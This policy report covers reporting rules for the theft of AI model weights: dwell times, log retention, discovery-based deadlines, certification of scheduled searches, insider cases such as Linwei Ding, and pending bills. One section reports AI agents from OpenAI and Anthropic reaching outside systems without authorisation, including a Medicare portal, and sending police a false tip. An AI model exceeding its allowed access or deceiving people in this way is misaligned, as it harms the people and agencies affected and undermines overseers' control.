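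BRICKSTORM shows the same effect. Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. The 393-day average, which Google published in September 2025, could not include those later discoveries.

This also makes trends in dwell time hard to interpret. If companies start searching their old records properly, they will find intrusions that began years ago, and the measured dwell time will rise even though security has improved. A regulator who judged developers by their average dwell time would penalise the ones that searched hardest. Mandiant's sample also includes only organisations that called in Mandiant, which might have had unusually difficult breaches or might be richer and better defended than most.

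### How long AI companies took to notice their own agents

There are no comparable public figures for thefts of frontier weights. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their own AI agents had reached outside systems during tests or training. These cases give some idea of how quickly the two companies notice unusual activity on computers they control, though not of how often weights are stolen.

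An OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June while looking up public spending on medicines. OpenAI noticed this in mid-August, when it reviewed older activity after the Hugging Face incident, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), OpenAI found a similar case on a New South Wales government website only on 29 September, and told the state after a 48-hour review.

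In a different kind of incident, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

| Incident | Took place | Company noticed | Company gave notice | Time hidden | Time from noticing to notice |
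|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | About 58 days | About 26 days |
| New South Wales website (OpenAI) | June | 29 September | About 1 October | 91 to 120 days | About 2 days |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Roughly 2 months | Up to about 2 weeks |

The first of the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted dates from May, so it went unreported for at least four months.

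In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to write to the agency around 18 August, some 23 days earlier than it did, reducing the total delay from 84 days to about 61. The company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In the New South Wales case, the same rule would have changed nothing, because the company took three or four months to discover the breach and then reported it within about two days.

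The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email on 11 September. It told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the minister responsible for the public service conceded that the handling could be better, and that the inbox tended to attract hoaxes.

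By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still searching its old records. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company expected its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months. Some of the remaining incidents will have gone undetected for at least six months by the time OpenAI finds them.

A theft of weights might stay hidden for longer than these incidents, because the agents ran on the developers' own computers and left detailed records, while a skilled spy tries to leave none. But a theft might also be found sooner, because a security team looks for intruders every day, and OpenAI began this review of its agents only after the attack on Hugging Face. Like Mandiant's data, the record of these incidents leaves out cases that nobody detected. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their record of agent misbehaviour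 contains only what someone observed and a company chose to disclose.

### Shorter deadlines and faster detection

If the clock starts at detection and the company uses all the time it has, the authority hears of the breach only after the dwell time (the time from the intruder's first access to detection) plus the full reporting period.

If a breach goes undetected for 200 days and the company then takes the full 15 days allowed to report it, the authorities learn of it 215 days after it began. Cutting the deadline to one day reduces the total to 201 days, or by about 7 per cent. Keeping the 15-day deadline but detecting the breach in half the time reduces it to 115 days, or by 47 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for Mandiant's figures.

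| Dwell time | Total with a 15-day deadline | Total with a 1-day deadline | Saved by the shorter deadline | Saved by halving dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29 days | 15 days | 48% | 24% |
| 122 days | 137 days | 123 days | 10% | 45% |
| 200 days | 215 days | 201 days | 7% | 47% |
| 393 days | 408 days | 394 days | 3% | 48% |

The two measures save the same amount of time when a breach goes undetected for 28 days. The shorter deadline saves more when the breach is detected sooner, so it works well against criminals who are noticed quickly but poorly against spies who stay hidden for longer.

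This comparison slightly undervalues deadlines, because a legislature can change a deadline with one amendment, while nobody knows how to halve dwell times by law. Changing deadlines and reducing dwell times also don't compete for the same money, so a legislature can pursue both. A prompt report may also help the authority find other victims of the same intruder.

Suppose a spy infiltrates three developers on the same day. Without a duty to report, they would find the spy after 200, 300 and 400 days, for a total of 900 days undetected. If the first developer takes 15 days to report, and the authority and the other two need another 15 days to pass on the warning and search, the other two find the spy on day 230 and the total falls to 660. With a one-day deadline, they find the spy on day 216 and the total falls to 632. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a duty to report, which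 saves 240 days, while shortening the deadline saves another 28.

### Keeping logs for long enough

The most direct remedy is to require developers to monitor the systems that hold their weights and keep records. The rule would name the systems it covers, such as the machines that store weights, the accounts that can read them and the network equipment in between. The developer would record every reading of the weights and every large outgoing transfer, and immediately copy each record to separate storage that an intruder on the main systems can't alter. It would also set an alarm for any system that stops sending records, investigate each alarm within a fixed number of days, and keep the records for a fixed period.

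Many companies keep logs for 90 days. If such a company finds an intruder on day 393, the average for the BRICKSTORM campaign, it has no logs from the first 303 days. Yoder and colleagues found that many BRICKSTORM intrusions had outlasted the victims' logs, so investigators could no longer tell how the spies got in. For this reason, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. Keeping them for two years would cover an average BRICKSTORM intrusion with about 11 months to spare.

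The clause for US defence contractors also uses a 90-day period, but it doesn't solve this problem because the period starts with the report, when older logs may already be gone.

Good logs would also make the report more useful. Mandiant points out that a company without them may have to assume and disclose the worst case, because it can't show what the intruder took. A law could require developers to report any intrusion near the weights unless their records rule out access to the weights. Developers with poor records would then have more to report, whereas a law that covers only confirmed exfiltration gives them an incentive to keep poor records.

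A duty to keep logs is fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector can check whether they exist. But logs help detect a breach only if someone reads them. OpenAI had enormous records of its agents' behaviour and still needed months to find out what they had done. Its review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny, so two days of it cost as much as California's maximum fine for a single violation. A rule limited to the few machines that hold weights would be much cheaper to follow and would require collecting less information about customers and staff, which is itself worth stealing.

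Some equipment can't keep proper logs. The BRICKSTORM spies concentrated on network devices that ordinary security software doesn't monitor and that companies often leave off their equipment lists. A developer could comply fully with a rule about its main servers and still miss an intruder on one of those devices. Voluntary federal guidance published in October 2026 recommends tamper-resistant logs, but the recommendation concerns incidents in which AI agents break through their controls.

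### A clock that starts when the company should have known

Another approach keeps the deadline but counts it from the day a reasonably careful company would have discovered the breach. American rules on health records, for example, treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Any employee's knowledge counts as the organisation's, unless that employee committed the breach.

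In the invented theft, the intruder copied the weights on 10 March and the company noticed on 1 September. If the copying had set off an alert that nobody opened, a regulator might decide that a careful team would have recognised the theft by 13 March. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would then have been due on 16 March. A company that reported on 4 September, three days after it noticed the theft, would be 172 days late.

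The threat of such a finding gives companies a reason to review their security alerts promptly, even if they would prefer not to know about a breach. A standard of reasonable belief doesn't give them that reason, because a company that has never looked at the evidence has no belief about it.

But almost any theft looks obvious in hindsight. In the earlier illustration, a developer's systems raised 10,000 alerts a year, nearly all of them false. A regulator has to judge what a careful team would have done with the alert that mattered when it arrived among about 30 others that day. Reasonable diligence also has no settled meaning yet for a company that guards frontier weights. A legislature could make the standard clearer by tying it to written duties, so that the reporting deadline starts running when the company should have opened an alert under its own time limit.

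A worse problem is that a company that discovers an old breach has a reason to hide it, because its report is already months overdue. If Congress combined this standard with the daily penalties in the FRONTIER Act, the company in the example would face up to $172 million in penalties if it reported the breach. Waiting another day would add only $1 million, and perhaps nobody else would ever find out. A sensible law would treat poor monitoring as a separate offence with a capped fine, and would lower the fine for a company that found the breach itself.

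Counting the deadline from the theft itself, which is how Clifford Chance interprets China's rules, would be even stricter. If a skilled spy hid the theft, the deadline could pass before the company discovered it, and the company would in effect be fined for being a victim.

### Scheduled searches and signed certificates

A company that must report the breaches it discovers can still choose not to look for them. Periodic certification requires the company to search at fixed intervals and sign a statement about the result.

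In each cycle, the authority would tell developers which systems to search and what signs to look for. The developer would search its live systems, backups and stored logs. A senior executive would then sign a statement confirming that the search took place and specifying its scope and methods, any systems it left out, and whether the company had reported everything it found. The authority would check some of the statements each year and could punish false ones.

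New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new AI office, already collects annual certificates from the banks and insurers it supervises. In them, the chief executive and the head of information security certify that the company materially complied with the department's cybersecurity rules, or acknowledge where it fell short. A bank can truthfully certify compliance without having searched for intruders that year, so a certificate for frontier developers would have to cover the search itself. Renewing it about every three months would be in line with S. 5601, a Senate bill that would require recertification every 90 days.

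How much the searches achieve depends on how good they are. Suppose each quarterly search finds a hidden intruder with probability 0.4, whatever happened in the earlier searches. The chance that the intruder is still hidden after *n* searches is 0.6ⁿ:

- after one search: 60 per cent
- after two: 36 per cent
- after three: 22 per cent
- after four: 13 per cent

A year of quarterly searches would catch most intruders, but slowly. Finding one takes 2.5 searches on average, and the intruder typically gets in halfway between two searches, so detection takes about two quarters, or six months. This is longer than Mandiant's median for espionage, so scheduled searches can only supplement daily monitoring. Monthly searches of the same quality would find an intruder in about two months on average.

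The figure of 13 per cent also assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the intruder, which is optimistic. If half of all intruders leave traces that the company's method finds 80 per cent of the time, and the other half leave none that it can see, the first search still succeeds 40 per cent of the time. But after four searches with the same method, about 50 per cent of the intruders are still hidden. The BRICKSTORM campaign suggests that this is a realistic concern. In several cases the spies had removed their software from the live systems, and investigators found it only in backup copies. A company that searched only its live systems could have repeated the search every week without finding it.

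The searches therefore have to vary. An authority could change the list of signs each quarter, require a different outside firm every year or two, and keep some of the dates secret. It could also test the searchers by having a trusted team place harmless traces in the company's systems and counting how many the company finds. One round of tests would give only a rough estimate. If a company finds four traces out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, so the authority would need to combine several rounds.

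A clean certificate is weak evidence that there is no intruder. If the authority thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer has a hidden intruder, one clean result from a search that finds 40 per cent of intruders should lower that estimate only to about 3 per cent. Officials may find the signature reassuring anyway, and executives will ask their lawyers to qualify it with phrases such as "to the best of my knowledge". The certificate is more useful for accountability. An executive who wants to hide a known theft has to sign a false statement instead of just keeping quiet, and the staff who ran the search will know that it is false.

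### Old breaches found late

Better searches will turn up old thefts, and some companies will wonder whether they still have to report them. A law should explicitly require them to, with the normal deadline running from discovery, however long ago the theft took place and whether or not the intruder has left. The law should also specify whether it covers thefts from before it took effect. Otherwise, a company that finds in 2027 that someone copied its weights in 2025 could argue that it doesn't have to report the theft.

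A report on a breach that went undetected for months should include some details that a report on a fresh breach may not need: the earliest known access, the date and manner of discovery, and the period for which records survive. If the logs go back six months, to April, and show the intruder from the start, the report should make clear that the intruder was first seen in April but may have entered earlier. With these details, the authority could also estimate how many versions of the model the intruder might have reached.

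The OpenAI notices show that this can work. The company found the New South Wales access while reviewing old records and told the state within days. A regulator could encourage similar reviews with a one-time amnesty of, say, six months, during which companies could report older thefts without a penalty for lateness.

Companies can also abuse the reporting of old breaches, because the authority can seldom check when a company discovered a breach. A company that has known about a theft for a year could stage a search, pretend to find the evidence and report the theft the next day. Dated alarms and messages in the company's records would expose this, but only if the authority asks for them. An amnesty would make this deception more attractive, so it should exclude companies that knew about the breach before they claimed to discover it.

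### Warnings from outside

Outsiders told the victim about the breach in a third of Mandiant's cases, so the law could also place duties on people who may see a theft before the developer does. Cloud companies are the obvious candidates when a developer keeps its weights on rented machines. A cloud company can see that several terabytes have left an account for an unfamiliar address, even if it can't read the contents. A law could require it to call the developer within 24 hours of noticing such a transfer from an account registered as holding frontier weights. That call would start the developer's own reporting period, as a warning does under India's directions.

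If the cloud company has 72 hours to tell the developer and the developer has another 72 to tell the authority, six days may pass before any official hears of the theft. It would be quicker for the cloud company to tell both at once. Developers would object that the authority would then hear about every large but legitimate transfer, and they move models between data centres all the time. They could reduce the number of these reports by registering transfers in advance. A reporting duty on cloud companies would not help a developer that keeps its weights in its own data centres. Some developers would also dislike sending a list of their most sensitive accounts to a cloud company that builds competing models.

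An intelligence agency may learn that a model was stolen before the company does, for example by intercepting a conversation about it or finding the files on a foreign server. The government then has to notify the company, the reverse of a normal report. The agency may hesitate, because a warning could reveal how it found out, and if the company suddenly fixes the vulnerability the spy used, the spy will know that someone is watching. A legislature could require the agency to warn the company within a set number of days unless a senior official approves a delay in writing and reviews it every month. The public could not check whether the agency followed this rule, although a congressional committee could.

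The warnings need to describe the intruders' behaviour, because their control addresses may be useless to the next victim. In the BRICKSTORM cases that Yoder and colleagues examined, the spies never used the same control address at two victims, so a list of known addresses would have missed them. A description of what they did after entering, such as logging in from devices that normally do not log in to anything, could help another company find them.

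Independent researchers can also help detect breaches. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found agents looking for weaknesses in three public data services between May and June. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) stresses that Transluce saw no successful break-in and linked only two of the three cases to OpenAI. Even an uncertain tip like this would give a developer a date and a place to start looking. Developers need a staffed contact point for such tips, or the warning may sit unread, as OpenAI's own email did for a day in Australia.

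### Does a clock that starts at discovery reward not looking?

Critics of reporting deadlines that start at discovery argue that a company that never looks for breaches never has to report any. A simple calculation shows which part of this argument is right.

Suppose it costs a company $1 million to search its systems for signs of a breach. There is a 5 per cent chance that a spy has broken in, and a 40 per cent chance that the search would find the evidence if one has, so the chance of success is 2 per cent. If the spy is still inside, finding them saves the company $100 million because it can protect its next model, which makes the search worth $2 million on average. If the company had to report what it found, and doing so cost it $30 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, the search would still be worth 0.02 × $70 million, or $1.4 million. That is more than the search costs, so the company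 should go ahead.

The result changes if the spy has finished and left. The company can't get the weights back, so finding the evidence might save it only $60 million, mostly by revealing the weakness before someone else exploits it. A duty to report cuts the value of the search from $1.2 million to $600,000, so a sensible company that would otherwise have paid for the search no longer does. These amounts are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. A company has strong reasons of its own to look for an intruder who is still there, but much weaker reasons to look for a finished theft. Governments most need to hear about finished thefts because they may not learn of them in any other way.

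The available evidence doesn't suggest that deadlines that start at discovery have made companies stop looking for breaches. In Mandiant's data, the share of victims that found the breach themselves rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2025, when many of them were subject to such deadlines. This is weak evidence, since detection tools also improved and the victims that never looked aren't in the sample. OpenAI continued its review even though it was expensive and kept producing embarrassing notices. But it began that review after a public scandal, and a company whose problems are still secret is under less pressure to investigate.

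Existing law offers only limited help against deliberate ignorance. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but the US Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that this requires someone to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that merely spends little on searching for breaches meets neither condition.

Compulsory searches deal with most of the objection, because the company no longer chooses whether to look. The penalty for skipping one needn't be enormous. In the example of the finished theft, a search costs the company $1 million and is worth $600,000 to it on average, for an average loss of $400,000. If inspectors catch one skipped search in four, any fine above $1.6 million makes skipping unprofitable. A company could still search badly on purpose, by hiring a cheap contractor to check only a few systems, and then truthfully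 certify that it had searched. Inspectors would have trouble proving intent, but they could at least tell from the planted traces that the searches weren't finding much.

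## Employees who leave or misuse their access

A search for intruders can miss an employee who steals files, because the employee's account is authorized to open them. Employees also resign regularly, often to join a competitor, and nearly all of them take nothing. A reporting rule for insiders has to cover the few thefts without requiring a report for every resignation.

### Which events to report

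The debate about insiders often confuses ordinary departures, departures with signs of copying, and misuse of access by current employees. The table shows one workable way to treat them, though no current law follows it exactly.

| Event | Report it? | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary departure | No | Nobody outside the company | No deadline |
| Departure with signs of copying | Yes, if the files may include weights or a way to reach them | The authority that handles breaches, and the FBI if a crime seems likely | 72 hours from reasonable belief; at once if the person may be about to go abroad |
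| Misuse by a current employee | Yes, on the same test | The same, without alerting the employee | 72 hours from reasonable belief; at once if the copying is still going on |

When a researcher resigns without copying anything, authorities have nothing to act on. The researcher leaves with a lot of knowledge, but that is usually legal in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. The state voids most noncompete agreements, and its courts won't bar people from a job just because they will inevitably remember their former employer's secrets. The company should still close the researcher's account on the last day and check what they opened and copied in the preceding months. It could then report in its periodic certificate how many people with access to weights had left and how many of these checks it had completed.

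If the check turns up copying, the company needs to act quickly, because the person may soon start a new job or leave the country. But it first has to find out what the files were. People who are leaving also save payslips, photos and performance reviews, and software that counts files can't easily distinguish these from source code.

Reporting laws often refer to "unauthorised access", which may not cover misuse by a current employee, because an engineer who works on the weights has permission to open them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer crime law, because he was allowed to use the database. A company could make a similar argument about a reporting law. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act partly avoid this problem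 by listing exfiltration separately, but that only helps once the company believes that a file has left its systems. A legislature could fix this by also covering access for a purpose that the company did not permit.

The company may also want to watch a suspect for a few days before confronting them, to find out where the files are going. A confidential report needn't interfere with this, and investigators may have good reasons to ask the company to wait.

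### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company involved hardware and software designs rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him permission to see confidential information about them. He copied designs for Google's AI chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

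Prosecutors' count of what he took grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500 files and the later indictment more than 1,000. At the trial, the evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, Ding also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another, and told Google about neither. The two indictments give these dates:

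| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal account |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of these uploads |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second account while in China |
| 8 December 2023 | Google, having detected the December upload, questions him; he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
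| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of his startup, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicts him |

Google took 587 days from the first upload to find the main theft. According to The Wire China, it apparently did so only because of a tip. The trial judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

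The next table applies two deadlines to these dates, on the assumption that a law had covered trade secrets of this kind.

| Start of the clock | Report due under a 72-hour rule | Report due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December, when Google questioned him | 11 December | 23 December |
| 29 December, when it found the earlier uploads | 1 January | 13 January |

Counting from 29 December, a 72-hour report would have reached the authorities six days before Ding's flight, while a 15-day report could have arrived six days after it. An insider about to fly out is therefore one of the clearer cases for a short deadline. The FBI went to Ding's home on the eighth day, although no AI law required Google to contact the bureau. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the head of the FBI's San Francisco office said that existing relationships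 with companies help the bureau speed up priority investigations. A legal deadline would matter more at a company that had no such contacts or preferred to settle the matter quietly.

Counting from 8 December would have meant a report on 11 December, before Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in the last two weeks before he resigned. But an official would probably have set the report aside, because it would have described an employee who had moved some files, offered an innocent explanation and signed a statement that he had deleted them.

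Google already logged file transfers, so it could have found Ding's uploads from the previous year on 8 December if it had searched the rest of his history. It found them when it searched his records in late December. A duty to review a person's whole record after one suspicious transfer could have brought the discovery forward by three weeks, which is longer than the 12-day difference between the two deadlines.

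None of the American state laws would cover a theft like this today, even if it injured someone, because chip designs are not model weights. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover it either. That is defensible for a rule about models, since nobody can run Gemini with only the designs for its chip. But a legislature that wants reports of all serious thefts from AI developers will need to list more assets in its law.

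In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned those convictions on 20 August, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts, which the judge called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

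After an 11-day trial, the jury and the judge disagreed about whether Ding had meant to help a foreign government, so the duty to report should depend on what the person copied, not on their motive.

### What xAI alleges about Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned to take a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, Li copied confidential files on 25 July and resigned three days later. The company says that it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting on 14 August to taking files and trying to hide the evidence.

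These are one side's claims. Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order in early September 2025 that kept Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A judge can grant such an order on early evidence, without deciding who is right, to prevent harm while a case is pending. Ding's theft convictions, by contrast, required a jury to find the facts proved beyond reasonable doubt. In February 2026 Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not alleged facts showing misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

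If xAI's dates are right, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 14 August and a 15-day rule by 26 August. A check of Li's account on the day he resigned might have found the copying two weeks before the routine review did.

It's less clear what a national security agency would have done with the report. If files move from one American developer to another, the harm is mostly commercial and a civil court can deal with it. The agency might still want to know, because on the third day nobody can be sure where the files will end up. But developers compete fiercely for researchers, and some would be tempted to report a departing employee to make trouble for the rival that hired them. A law should therefore punish knowingly false reports, and a report about an employee should not by itself give the company any advantage in a lawsuit.

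### Proposals for Pentagon contractors

On 7 October 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, about insiders at AI companies. According to IANS, he warned that a malicious employee could reveal military uses of AI, steal weights or plant hidden weaknesses in defence systems. He wanted the Pentagon to ask developers about their counterintelligence measures, their most sensitive assets and their controls on employees' access. The letter identified no new case of espionage, but cited Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the judge had overturned seven weeks earlier. Ding's theft convictions still support Banks's point that insiders are dangerous, but they are weaker evidence of Beijing's involvement.

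A week before the letter, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill covers companies that meet two tests. A company must have, or be seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill therefore covers both the large developers and the contractors that build on their models.

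The Defense Department would have 180 days to write the regulations. Contractors would then have to describe how they vet staff, control access, reduce insider threats, secure their supply chains and prevent the theft of weights. They would also have to report known or suspected material incidents, such as espionage, unauthorised access, theft and sabotage. They would have to submit all of this with any bid for a contract and recertify it at least every 90 days. Contractors would have 72 hours to give notice of anything that presents an acute national security risk, and the defence secretary would have seven days to pass the notice on to the armed services committees of both chambers. This part grew out of Gillibrand's earlier bill, S. 4656.

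"Suspected" is a lower standard than reasonable belief, which suits insider cases because they often begin with one odd transfer. But the bill leaves a long gap between its two deadlines. Suppose a contractor recertifies on 1 March, begins to suspect an engineer on 2 March, and decides that the risk is not acute. The contractor can wait until 30 May to tell the Pentagon. In the Ding case, Google might well have treated the upload it found in early December as minor and waited until the next certificate to report it. The regulations could prevent this by classifying any suspected copying of weights as an acute risk.

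S. 5601 also works through contracts, so a developer without large defence contracts would have no duty under it, however valuable its weights were. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

A House proposal is broader but imposes no duties on companies. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance within 180 days on insider threats at its AI contractors, then assess the risks and update the guidance within a year. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, set no minimum contract value. The guidance would identify sensitive roles and systems, recommend safeguards based on how sensitive a person's access is, and cover vetting, monitoring and the detection of unusual behaviour. The text states that no contractor has to adopt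 any of it, and it contains no duty to report an incident.

The Jackson text doesn't mention departing employees, and neither does The Vanguard USA's account of what S. 5601 would require companies to report. A resignation could still matter under S. 5601 if the company suspected a theft or saw an acute risk. The Pentagon could also ask how a contractor handles departing employees when it asks about access controls.

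Neither S. 5601 nor Jackson's amendment was binding when its sponsors put it forward. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Jackson submitted his amendment in June to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. His amendment would not require any notices even if it became law. Banks has spoken of bipartisan language in the annual defence bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The Congressional Record shows that he and Senator Adam Schiff also filed a separate amendment to the Senate's 2027 defence bill, S. 4784, on collaboration against AI security risks. The Senate left that amendment "on the table", meaning that members could still take it up.

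### What cleared contractors already report

Companies that handle American classified information have reported on their own staff for decades. Under the federal industrial security rule, a company must report "adverse information" about an employee with a security clearance, meaning information that casts doubt on the person's integrity or ability to protect secrets. The rule forbids reports based on rumour. If the employee resigns, the company must still report what it knew. It must also promptly tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its sites.

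These contractors also report when a cleared employee leaves, even if nothing is wrong. The government investigated the person, granted the clearance and keeps a file on it, so it needs to know when the person no longer requires access. Most AI researchers have no clearance, so if OpenAI reported that one of them had resigned, the agency would have no file to update or decision to make.

Some staff at AI companies hold security clearances for defence work, and their employers must already report information that casts doubt on their integrity. If a cleared engineer seemed to have copied model weights without permission, the company would probably have to report it, even though the weights aren't classified. Congress would have to create a new duty to cover other staff. It could copy the existing rule's ban on reporting rumours and its requirement to report even if the employee resigns, without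 requiring clearances for thousands of people.

| | S. 5601 | House amendment | Rule for cleared contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Large Pentagon AI contractors | Contractors that build, maintain or run AI for the Pentagon and have access to AI systems or technical information | Companies cleared for classified work |
| What companies report | Security policies, and known or suspected incidents | Nothing | Adverse information about cleared staff, and possible espionage |
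| Deadline | With bids and every 90 days; 72 hours for acute risks | None | Promptly for possible espionage |
| Ordinary departures | Not listed | Not mentioned | Yes, for cleared staff |

### Privacy, nationality and whistleblowers

Unlike a report about a hacked server, a report about an insider concerns a named person, who may have done nothing wrong. That person's career or visa could suffer if the suspicion spreads. To reduce this risk, the first notice could leave out the name and give only the person's role, level of access and the files involved. The authority could ask for the name when it opens an investigation, and delete the report after a fixed period if the suspicion proves unfounded. The company would have to be able to give the name immediately in urgent cases, such as when someone like Ding has a flight booked.

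Employment lawyers would also worry that employees named in reports would sue for defamation. In *Becker v. Philco* (1967), a federal appeals court held that an employee could not sue a cleared contractor for defamation over a report the government had required. A new law could give similar protection to companies that report in good faith. The law should also stop the authority from passing unproven suspicions to an employee's next employer, where they would probably do the most damage.

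Discrimination by nationality is a more serious danger, because some politicians describe the threat in terms of nationality. Banks has singled out Chinese nationals in American laboratories, including in his April letters with Senator Grassley. In the Ding case, Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

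Nationality would also be a bad trigger for practical reasons. Suppose 1,500 people across the industry can read frontier weights, 300 of them are Chinese nationals, and two of the 1,500 are thieves. Even if both thieves were among the 300, a rule requiring reports on every Chinese national would produce 298 reports about innocent people. It would also give companies a reason to reject Chinese researchers, which American employment law generally forbids. A rule about "foreign persons", as US export controls define them, might not have covered Ding, because he became a permanent resident in 2021 and export controls generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

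Whistleblowers pose a harder problem, because an employee who copies documents to show a regulator can look like a thief. If the company must report unusual copying, it may report a whistleblower before they reach the regulator. Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this may not cover an engineer who is worried about something dangerous but legal.

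The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former staff and contractors from retaliation if they disclose dangers that an AI company has failed to deal with, or security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal its technology. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November, after Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September.

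A reporting law could add its own protections for employees who raise concerns. It could require each report to state whether the suspected employee had recently raised a safety or legal concern, so that officials would know to treat the company's account with caution. The authority could also refuse to tell a company whether a suspect was one of the authority's sources. Lawmakers have a practical reason to include these protections, since an employee may be the only person willing to reveal a theft that the company has hidden.

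### Combining access with unusual copying

The objection about volume can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose that ten developers each employ 3,000 people, that 15 per cent leave every year, that one person in 20 can read the weights, and that two of the leavers with such access steal something each year. An alarm for unusual copying goes off for one of those two and for 4 per cent of the innocent leavers.

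| What triggers a report | Reports a year | Thieves among the people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure | 4,500 | 2 |
| Departure of someone with access to weights | 225 | 2 |
| The same, plus unusual copying | About 10 | 1 |

The combined trigger misses one of the two thieves, but it produces only ten reports, so officials could look into every one. If they received a notice for each of 4,500 departures, they would have no way to tell which two mattered.

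There is no good reason to limit this trigger to people who are leaving. Ding copied files for almost a year and didn't resign until nearly eight months after his last upload. If 4 per cent of the 1,275 people with access who stay in their jobs also set off the trigger each year, that would add about 51 reports, for a total of roughly 60. That is a little more than one a week across the whole industry, before companies weed out false alarms.

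The alarm's definition of "unusual" matters as much as who it covers. Ding copied about 1,000 files over 346 days, or about three a day, which wouldn't stand out on any single day. An alarm would need to add up each person's copying over months and compare it with what colleagues in the same job normally copy. The alarm for weights could be much stricter. Few people ever need to move weight files, so one unexplained copy should be enough to trigger it.

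## Theft or leakage of evaluation data

Few people at a developer ever need to move model weights, but test questions and results are routinely shared. Developers send them to outside evaluators, academics post them online, and hosting companies store them. Whether a leak should be reported depends on what leaked, because making a test unreliable is a different kind of harm from revealing how to grow a virus.

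### Four kinds of evaluation data

| Kind of data | Harm from a leak | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions and answer keys, which the tester keeps private | Later scores become unreliable | Write new questions |
| Test sets about weapons or hacking | Readers learn dangerous things | None for weapons; software companies can fix the flaws that hacking tests use |
| Results and transcripts | Attackers learn where a model's safeguards fail | Fix the weakness and test again |
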